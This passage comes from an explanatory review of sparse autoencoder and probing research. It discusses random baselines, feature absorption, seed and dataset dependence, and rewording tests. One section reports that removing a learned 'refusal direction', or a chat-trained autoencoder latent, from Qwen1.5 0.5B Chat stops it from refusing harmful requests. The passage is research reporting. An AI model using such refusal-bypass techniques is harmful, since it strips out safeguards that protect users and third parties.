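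The latents also did not interfere with one another. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. For example, if one latent raises "science" by 2 and "past tense" by 1, and another raises "past tense" by 3, steering both raises "past tense" by 4. The first latent still changes "past tense", which it was not supposed to affect. One weakness of the experiment is that it measured success with probes rather than the generated text. Setting a latent to five times its usual maximum may also cause side effects that don't occur at normal values.

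### How far the artificial results carry over

Real activations may have structure that helps an autoencoder and that artificial ones lack. In the main test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, each feature occurred independently of the others. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. This doesn't follow, because their artificial activations were also unusually crowded. The estimate that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use for the number of dimensions needed, with *n* features and *k* active at once, is roughly

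k · ln(n/k)

For 3,200 features with 20 active, the formula gives about 102 dimensions, slightly more than the 100 available. If Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features with 160 active, it would need about 980 dimensions, and its activations have 2,304. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out a constant and nobody knows how many features Gemma-2-2B has, but it suggests that the artificial task could be harder than the real one in this respect.

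To answer the objection about independence more directly, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set whose features are correlated. With 20 latents active, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 77–84% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.31–0.44. For top-k, the figures were 90% and 0.64. The gap between reconstruction and recovery therefore doesn't depend on the features being independent. These results show that good reconstruction doesn't prove the directions are correct, but they don't measure what share of a real network's features an autoencoder has found.

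### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, in which each word is given a random label and a probe is trained to predict that label from the network's activations. If "dog" has label 7, it has that label everywhere in the training and test data. The network cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with each word.

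Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. (The steering measure of the same name is unrelated.) Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The complex probe's selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the simpler one, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can change a conclusion. In ELMo, an early language model, the first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech, but the second gave much better selectivity.

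Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but not whether the network did anything useful. A simple probe with high selectivity may be using information that was already in the input words. Testing the network's contribution requires a different network as a control.

### Random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in 20 comes out positive by chance.

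The paper repeats the exercise with a random version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for the number of tests removes the correlations, but the probe's success needs another explanation. The paper proposes running the same analysis on *B* random networks and computing

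p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The test had different results in three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The difference did grow in the later layers.
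- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places.** In Pythia-160M, the network's initial representations of the place names, called embeddings, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the advantage over the random ones was clear.

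A random network's activations still depend on the input, and a word like "terrible" predicts a bad review whether or not any later layer has learned anything. The paper accepts this, and warns against concluding that the other BERT layers lack information about parts of speech. These facts support the claim that a concept is decodable from a layer, but not the stronger claim that the network learned to compute the concept, which requires the trained network to do better than the random one. A non-significant result doesn't show that the network failed to learn the concept, since a larger test might detect a small difference.

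The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found latents with apparently sensible meanings in transformers that had never been trained. The structure of the input probably explains this. If a latent is active whenever the word "food" appears, "food" is an accurate label for it even in a random network, so the label's accuracy is not evidence that training produced the feature.

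*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a broader lesson, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

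For a probe, a question might be whether a text is positive, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and *D* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers would then report the remaining error, how much the result varies between runs, and how it compares with suitable controls. If several explanations do equally well, they should report all of them.

The choice of control depends on the claim. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made a difference, while randomising only the layers after the embeddings tests whether those layers added anything. None of these controls solves the non-uniqueness problem, because several incompatible explanations can do better on the trained network than on a randomised one. The framework requires researchers to say which questions they chose, but they can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation.

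### Partly random autoencoders

Another kind of control keeps the trained network but randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of such autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first fixed the latents' directions at random values. The second fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

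These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

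According to the paper's summary, the restricted versions match the fully trained autoencoder, but this comparison uses the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version matches on all of them. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. However, the gaps in probing and causal editing are often small, and their small size needs explaining.

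The probing result is the strongest evidence against a standard measure, in which researchers select the latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it and train a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing scores 0.5, so fixed random directions keep most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. The network itself is trained, so even random directions can pick up real information in its activations, and a good score is evidence about the activations more than about the autoencoder.

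Causal editing results are harder to interpret. For example, researchers swap latent values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version of BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. One autoencoder that failed to reconstruct anything still scored 0.485. These similar scores mostly show that the trained autoencoders also edited poorly at those layers. At layer 12, where editing did work, using fixed random directions removed most of the advantage.

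To measure interpretability, one language model labelled each latent, and another used the label to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% accurate for the version that kept its directions near their random starting points. With a fixed random encoder, accuracy exceeded 70% for only about 30% of latents, so this measure detects some of what training adds.

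The version that keeps directions near their starting points is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Even if a feature's direction is perpendicular to the starting point, the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's good scores are therefore compatible with a fair amount of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent is extremely unlikely to reach a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature by starting near it, but this doesn't rule out useful partial matches.

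Top-k did well on the artificial data but had no comparable advantage on Gemma-2-2B. Its restricted versions remained competitive with the fully trained version, as they did for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that autoencoders don't work. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

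### Measures that detect training

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for measures that pass such a check. They used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and photographs that people had labelled for bird attributes or the objects in a scene. For the check, they used CLIP and compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations.

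Three existing measures failed at least partly. The monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another, hardly changed between the conditions. A related score based on predicting attributes from latents failed on the bird photographs but not on the scenes. The third, which measures whether images close together in the original activations stay close together in the latents, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The first two measures were designed for individual latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole autoencoder, so the test may be a little unfair to them.

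Two measures that Klotz and colleagues developed passed the tests. The first, MATCHScore, compares the images on which a latent is active with the images that people labelled with an attribute, and can combine up to three latents per attribute. An untrained autoencoder scores above zero on it, and scores higher with a larger dictionary because more latents produce more chance matches. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained score when they compare dictionary sizes.

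The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image generator changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted. The latents matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Trained autoencoders scored well above zero, while the untrained one and the random activations scored close to zero.

The two measures sometimes diverge. For top-k autoencoders on the bird photographs, MATCHScore mostly rose with dictionary size, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained latents that correlated better with the labels but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. On the scenes, configurations with better matches did not generally have a higher TAPAScore.

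Both measures passed an easier check than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, since a wholly untrained autoencoder is a weaker baseline than one with a single random part. MATCHScore resembles probing with one latent, where random directions did almost as well as trained ones. TAPAScore is more demanding because it changes the attribute directly, but it does so in the image rather than in the activation. A high score therefore shows that the latents follow the attribute, but doesn't show whether the network uses them.

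## Whether retrained and resized autoencoders agree on basic units

Early work on sparse autoencoders raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would list all of a network's true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a safety use for such a list. Researchers might be able to confirm that a model never lies by checking that no feature for lying is ever active. This check would be unreliable if the list were incomplete, because the feature for lying could be missing.

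Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its units divides into smaller ones. Researchers can test whether autoencoders find canonical units without knowing the true features, by changing the dictionary size or random seed and checking whether the units stay the same. Agreement wouldn't prove the units correct, since two runs can make the same mistake, but disagreement would mean that at least one run failed to find canonical units or that none exist.

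The first sign that autoencoders of different sizes might disagree on basic units was feature splitting, in which one latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite a 2023 example from Bricken and others, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting could be harmless if larger autoencoders only described the same things in more detail, although it would still be unclear which level of detail the network uses. But larger autoencoders also seemed to add new information. Templeton reported in 2024 that one had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Nobody had a systematic way to separate new information from finer detail.

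### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed such a method, called stitching. They trained eight ReLU autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The number of latents doubled from each autoencoder to the next larger one, from 768 to 98,304. They also used two published autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so researchers can copy a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it rises, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now counts it twice.

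Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger autoencoder's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. On GPT-2, latents below 0.7, which they called novel latents, tended to lower the error when added to the smaller autoencoder. Latents above 0.7, which they called reconstruction latents, tended to raise it. On Gemma the dividing line was 0.4, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would be novel on GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent on Gemma.

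Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller autoencoder have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's error was 2.70 on text where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. In the larger autoencoder, this gap was half as big. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest autoencoder cut its error by almost 10%.

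Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts, so Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, so the larger autoencoder described the same information more sparsely. The paper is inconsistent about how the swaps affect the error. The main text says they lower it on average, but an appendix caption says they generally raise it. The errors for the two smallest autoencoders support the main text. The smaller one has an error of 2.72, which falls to about 2.45 when the novel latents are added. The complete larger autoencoder has an error of 2.22, so the swaps together must account for most of the remaining drop. Single swaps could still raise the error in most cases if a few lower it a lot.

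The novel latents found by stitching show that smaller dictionaries omit information present in the activations. Nothing suggests that the largest dictionary is complete either, since the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, still lowered reconstruction error by about 6%. However, these results all rely on reconstruction error, and the tests on artificial data showed that wrong directions can reconstruct activations well. A novel latent that carries missing information therefore isn't necessarily a feature of the network.

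### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller autoencoder. This would be expected if the larger autoencoder had merged simple latents into combinations, as in the colour-and-shape example. To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 autoencoder. It had to rebuild each direction from a set of 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active at a time.

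The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby split into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Some parts are less obvious, such as the meta-latent for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each meta-latent. For each of 1,000 latents, it then had to use the descriptions of the latent's meta-latents to pick it out of five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, whereas guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from that autoencoder and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly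 worse. The large dictionary's latents are therefore, to a large extent, combinations of a small dictionary's latents.

These results are weaker evidence of divisibility than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the parts it found leave out almost half of the variation among latents. A meta-SAE can also divide a direction that the network uses as a single unit. Suppose the network stores Einstein as one item and places it near other scientists and other Germans because they appear in similar texts. The direction would then be close to a sum of "scientist" and "German" even if no later layer separated the two. To show that the parts are more basic to the network, researchers would have to intervene on them.

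### Feature absorption

A latent can also stay off for some examples of its concept, as the "red" latent does for red squares. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They looked for it in language models using the task of identifying a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known.

The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with an unfinished line for a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. For each probe, they then searched published autoencoders, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent with the most similar encoder weights, and compared how well the probe and the latent detected the first letter. None of the autoencoders did as well as the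 probes.

One latent in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on the word "short", even though a "starts with S" probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But its activation on "short" is about five times the first latent's usual value, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

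Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting the "short" latent to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. Removing the latent had no significant effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction. So the model uses the information that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder has stored it in a latent that anyone would label "short" from the texts that activate it most.

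Chanin and colleagues also prove that the sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. Let *p* be the share of inputs that are the word "short" and *q* the share that are other words starting with S. Let δ be the amount of the "starts with S" direction that moves into the "short" latent, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. On the word "short", the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average penalty is

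p(2 − δ) + q

The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent is completely off for "short". If *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.20, full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the "short" latent's direction to grow longer as it absorbs the general latent's direction, but standard training prevents this growth. With the length fixed at 1, the penalty still falls, but only to about 0.27.

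This can happen even when an autoencoder has no spare latents. In an artificial test with four features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered all the features when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent switched off wherever the specific feature's latent was active. If the features' strengths varied slightly, the general latent often stayed on at a low value. If the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's value fell by about a third when both features were present. Partial absorption is harder to notice because the latent is still active and only its value is wrong.

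Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones and several they trained on two other models. They define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if every latent for the letter is inactive and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect than the rest. This criterion leaves out cases where several latents share the letter or where the main latent is weakly active, so the true rate is probably higher. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt.

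Autoencoders with smaller dictionaries and more active latents have less absorption, but changing these settings creates other problems. Stitching showed that a smaller dictionary omits more information. When few latents are active (a low L0), the first-letter latents miss many words but are usually right when they are active. At a high L0, they catch more words but also respond to words with other first letters. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second half, though it differed from letter to letter.

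Ordinary splitting is less of a problem than absorption. In one autoencoder, the letter L had one latent for capitals and another for lower case, and a researcher can find both and combine them. Absorption creates exceptions that can't be guessed from a latent's label. A latent named "deception" could be inactive on one particular kind of deception, and the texts that activate it most would not show the gap.

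### Different random seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers that depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same part of Pythia 160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one run with exactly one in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the directions and once on the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

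By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%. Adding more runs increases the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents still appeared in no other run, and the trend suggests some would remain unmatched however many runs one added.

Some of the unmatched latents respond to recognizable patterns. One responds to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and a language model could predict from that description where it would be active. Its closest partner in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to single characters inside longer words. On average, latents that recur in more runs have more accurate descriptions, but some latents with good descriptions appear in only one run, and someone who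 trained a single autoencoder would miss them.

Other comparisons found much more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changing the seed. Leask and colleagues also compared autoencoders of the same size and found a close match for 94% of latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs.

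| Model | Type of autoencoder | Latents | What must match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | ReLU | Several sizes | Direction | 94% |
| GPT-2 | Top-k | 16,384 | Direction | 75% |
| Pythia 160M | Top-k | 32,768 | Direction and encoder weights | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | Top-k | 131,000 | Direction and encoder weights | 30% |

These studies differ in several ways, but Paulo and Belrose varied some of the settings separately. Agreement fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at a time, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders agreed more than top-k ones, even at the same level of sparsity. The choice of matching algorithm made little difference. The type of autoencoder and its size are therefore the most likely explanations for the gap. Researchers have been moving towards larger dictionaries and larger models, where agreement is worse. All four figures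 are also lenient, since a similarity of 0.7 allows two "matching" directions to be about 45 degrees apart.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also responded more often to surface patterns. Descriptions generated by a language model mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. The unstable latents also had less effect. Deleting them hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity.

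They also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same part of the activation space. Suppose a network stores something in a plane with no preferred axes. One run might describe the plane with directions pointing north and east, and another with north-east and north-west. The runs would share no directions, but both would have found the same plane. On this account, seeds disagree partly because the choice of axes is arbitrary, as one would expect from the proofs about remixed coordinates. The evidence is only suggestive, because the shared region is large. By the paper's measure, the unstable directions spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

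The reassuring finding that unstable latents matter little is based on an average over ordinary text. A concept that is important for safety may be rare in that text, in which case deleting its latent would also barely change the average.

### Different training data

Refusal is one such concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied it in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the model's activations stops the model from refusing, so an autoencoder ought to find it.

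Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders with identical settings and 32,768 latents each, one on 400 million tokens of web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. On conversations, the web-text autoencoder explained 75% of the variance and the chat autoencoder explained 81%. The gap was larger when the researchers rebuilt the refusal direction from a limited number of latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder to do better than with a single latent from the chat autoencoder.

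The latents also differed. The most important one in the chat autoencoder was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The three most important in the web-text autoencoder included one that was often active at the end of the assistant's answers and one that responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Its closest equivalent to a refusal latent responded to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". Removing the chat autoencoder's best latent from the model also bypassed refusals more effectively than removing web-text latents, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

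This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a latent reserved for them would do little to reduce the average error. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on conversations with activations from the base model, which had no chat training, represented the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's activations.

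The experiment used one small model, one type of autoencoder and one training run for each data set, so chance differences between seeds could account for part of the gap. It still shows that an autoencoder's completeness depends on its training data. An autoencoder can leave out a concept that controls the model's behaviour and still have good general scores.

### Redesigned autoencoders

Some researchers have responded by changing how autoencoders train. Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries to try to reduce absorption. The first few hundred latents, for example, must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first few thousand, and so on. If "starts with S" is in the small group and "short" is not, switching off the "starts with S" latent on the word "short" worsens the small group's reconstruction. This works only when the general latent is in an earlier group than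 the specific one. It also doesn't guarantee correct directions, as the tests on artificial data showed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a related design that puts all the latents in order and makes training runs agree more.

To reduce seed dependence, they pooled the latents of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It explained almost as much variance as a standard autoencoder and was competitive with one on standard benchmarks. However, further training made some of the latents less stable again, so directions that don't recur are still useful for reconstruction. Selecting latents that recur also removes rare but meaningful ones that only one run finds.

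*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, studies a different kind of stability, whether a latent in a single autoencoder stays active when someone rewords the text. In a top-k autoencoder, a tiny change in the activation can push a latent from just above the cut-off to below it. Huang and colleagues add a training term that keeps the latents active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. For rare latents, this raised the chance of staying active by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. The method does not address whether two autoencoders find the same latents.

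The penalty in *MetaSAEs*, on directions that a meta-SAE can easily rebuild, targets divisibility. The two autoencoders train side by side, and the penalty for latent *i* is

exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here *dᵢ* is the latent's direction, *d̂ᵢ* is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the two differ more. The penalty is 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs the direction perfectly and close to 0 when it cannot reconstruct it.

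On GPT-2 large, the average correlation between latents' activity fell by 7.5%. An interpretability score rose by 7.6%, but only from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is based on whether a language model can use a latent's label to tell real examples from altered ones. Only 51.6% of the matched latents improved, though some of the new latents are clearly better. For example, an ordinary autoencoder had one latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Replacing activations with the new autoencoder's reconstructions increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary autoencoder. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the interpretability score rose by 8.6%, but the autoencoders had not finished training and the effects on correlation were small and mixed.

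These numbers show a small improvement, but they don't show that the units are indivisible. The penalty also applies to every direction that resembles a sum of others, though the paper concedes that a single latent for Einstein may be a good use of the dictionary.

### Judging the whole set

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have added one measure after another without first deciding what the set of latents is for. In their view, its purpose is to give explanations a set of basic units that people can understand. They derive five requirements from this:

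- No two latents represent the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents are active on any input.

Under a weaker standard than canonical units, a unit counts as atomic if an explanation treats it as a single item, even if someone could divide it further for another purpose. This standard makes the problem easier to solve, but it assumes a target list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has that list for a language model, so researchers can only check the standard's requirements indirectly.

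Most evaluations give each latent equal weight, although some latents account for far more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its value divided by the sum of all the latents' values. Across the autoencoders they evaluated, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some cases more than 30%. Suppose 990 of 1,000 latents have clear meanings, and the ten without clear meanings supply 30% of the activation. With equal weights, the autoencoder scores 99% for clarity, although the clear latents supply only 70% of the activation.

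Real autoencoders have this problem. Across hundreds of them, the most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Sparser autoencoders also tended to have more dominant latents, a pattern found in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design on GPT-2 Small. Stronger sparsity may therefore concentrate activity in a few poorly understood latents instead of dividing it into finer units. High dominance does not show that the network relies on a latent. Zhang and Wang note that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for using latents in causal explanations.

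### Models with readable units from the start

Another response is to build units into a network during training instead of looking for them afterwards. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They generated a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then trained the whole model with a layer of these concepts between the main network and its output. Each output score is exactly a sum of contributions that pass through this layer, so the model's developers can read how much a concept added to a word's score and change the output by raising or lowering that concept.

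Madsen and colleagues report that the model scored within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller training runs across a thousandfold range of compute, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, the reduction didn't grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. All of these results come from the model's developer, using its own measures.

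Building in the units avoids the question of uniqueness, because people choose the list. The list is still incomplete, because no set of concepts covers everything in a text, and part of the prediction still bypasses the labelled concepts. If something important passes through that part, researchers face the original problem again. The approach also can't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

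### Choosing a size for the task

Paulo and Belrose conclude, more modestly, that an autoencoder's latents should be treated as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features the model really uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

Their own tests support this advice, since no dictionary size was best for everything. When they used a single latent to predict labels such as the sentiment of product reviews, the effect of dictionary size varied across the eight data sets. When they deleted latents to remove one concept and leave others intact, larger dictionaries generally did worse. The tests covered only GPT-2 Small, and they don't rule out that a much larger dictionary or a different method would find canonical units.

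The advice works for tasks that can be scored, such as detecting a known concept in labelled text. A probe can often do those tasks too, and in the first-letter experiments it did better than the autoencoders. But the original reason for using an autoencoder was to find features that nobody had thought to look for, and those features have no labels to use in comparing dictionary sizes.

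## Whether concept readings survive rewording

Researchers can also test a concept reading by rewording the text instead of retraining the autoencoder. They change the wording but not the meaning, run both versions through the same network and the same autoencoder or probe, and compare the readings. If "The doctor examined the patient" activates a latent labelled "medicine", "The physician examined the patient" should activate it too. If it doesn't, the label is too broad, and the latent may respond only to the word "doctor".

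### Replacing one word with a synonym

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on five pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. The texts were mostly 5 to 30 tokens long and included harmful requests, business headlines, positive film reviews and sentences about the arts. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the activation at the end, where the model is about to name the topic.

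They compared the two versions of a text by their most active latents:

overlap = |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

Here *z* and *z′* are the latents' values for the original and the reworded text, and I_k(z) is the set of the *k* latents with the highest values in *z*. The numerator counts the latents in both sets. For example, with *k* = 4, the most active latents might be 12, 40, 77 and 305 on a film review, and 12, 40, 305 and 918 after it is reworded. Three of the four remain, so the overlap is 75%.

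For the synonym test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. These are the average overlaps:

| Model | Latents in the autoencoder | Top latents that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

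For comparison, Li and colleagues selected pairs of unrelated texts with overlaps below 30%, or below 35% for the smaller Gemma model. A reworded text therefore still looks much more like its original than like an unrelated text, but rewording replaces about three in ten of the top latents.

Li and colleagues also followed selected individual latents, and no synonym switched any of them on or off. Some had the lowest values on the original text. That these stayed off means little, because published autoencoders contain many latents that no text seems to activate. The others had the highest values, and that they stayed on is more reassuring, because it suggests that the turnover was mostly among weaker latents. The overlap ratio can exaggerate changes among weaker latents because it ignores their values. If latent 77 falls from 0.51 to 0.49 while latent 918 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the two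 trade places and the overlap drops by a quarter, even though the values have barely changed.

Deliberately chosen one-token changes had larger effects than synonyms. Li and colleagues used texts changed this way to test whether the network or the autoencoder caused these effects. They trained linear probes on the network's own activations to detect each data set's broad topic, such as whether a headline is about business. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 changed texts per probe, the share of missed detections rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it didn't rise in four of the twelve combinations of model and data set.

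The probe and the autoencoder read the same activation. The probe still detected the topic after the change, so the activation still contained it. Li and colleagues therefore place the instability in the autoencoder's step from activation to latents. A likely reason is the encoder's sharp cut-off, which Huang and colleagues addressed in their work on paraphrases.

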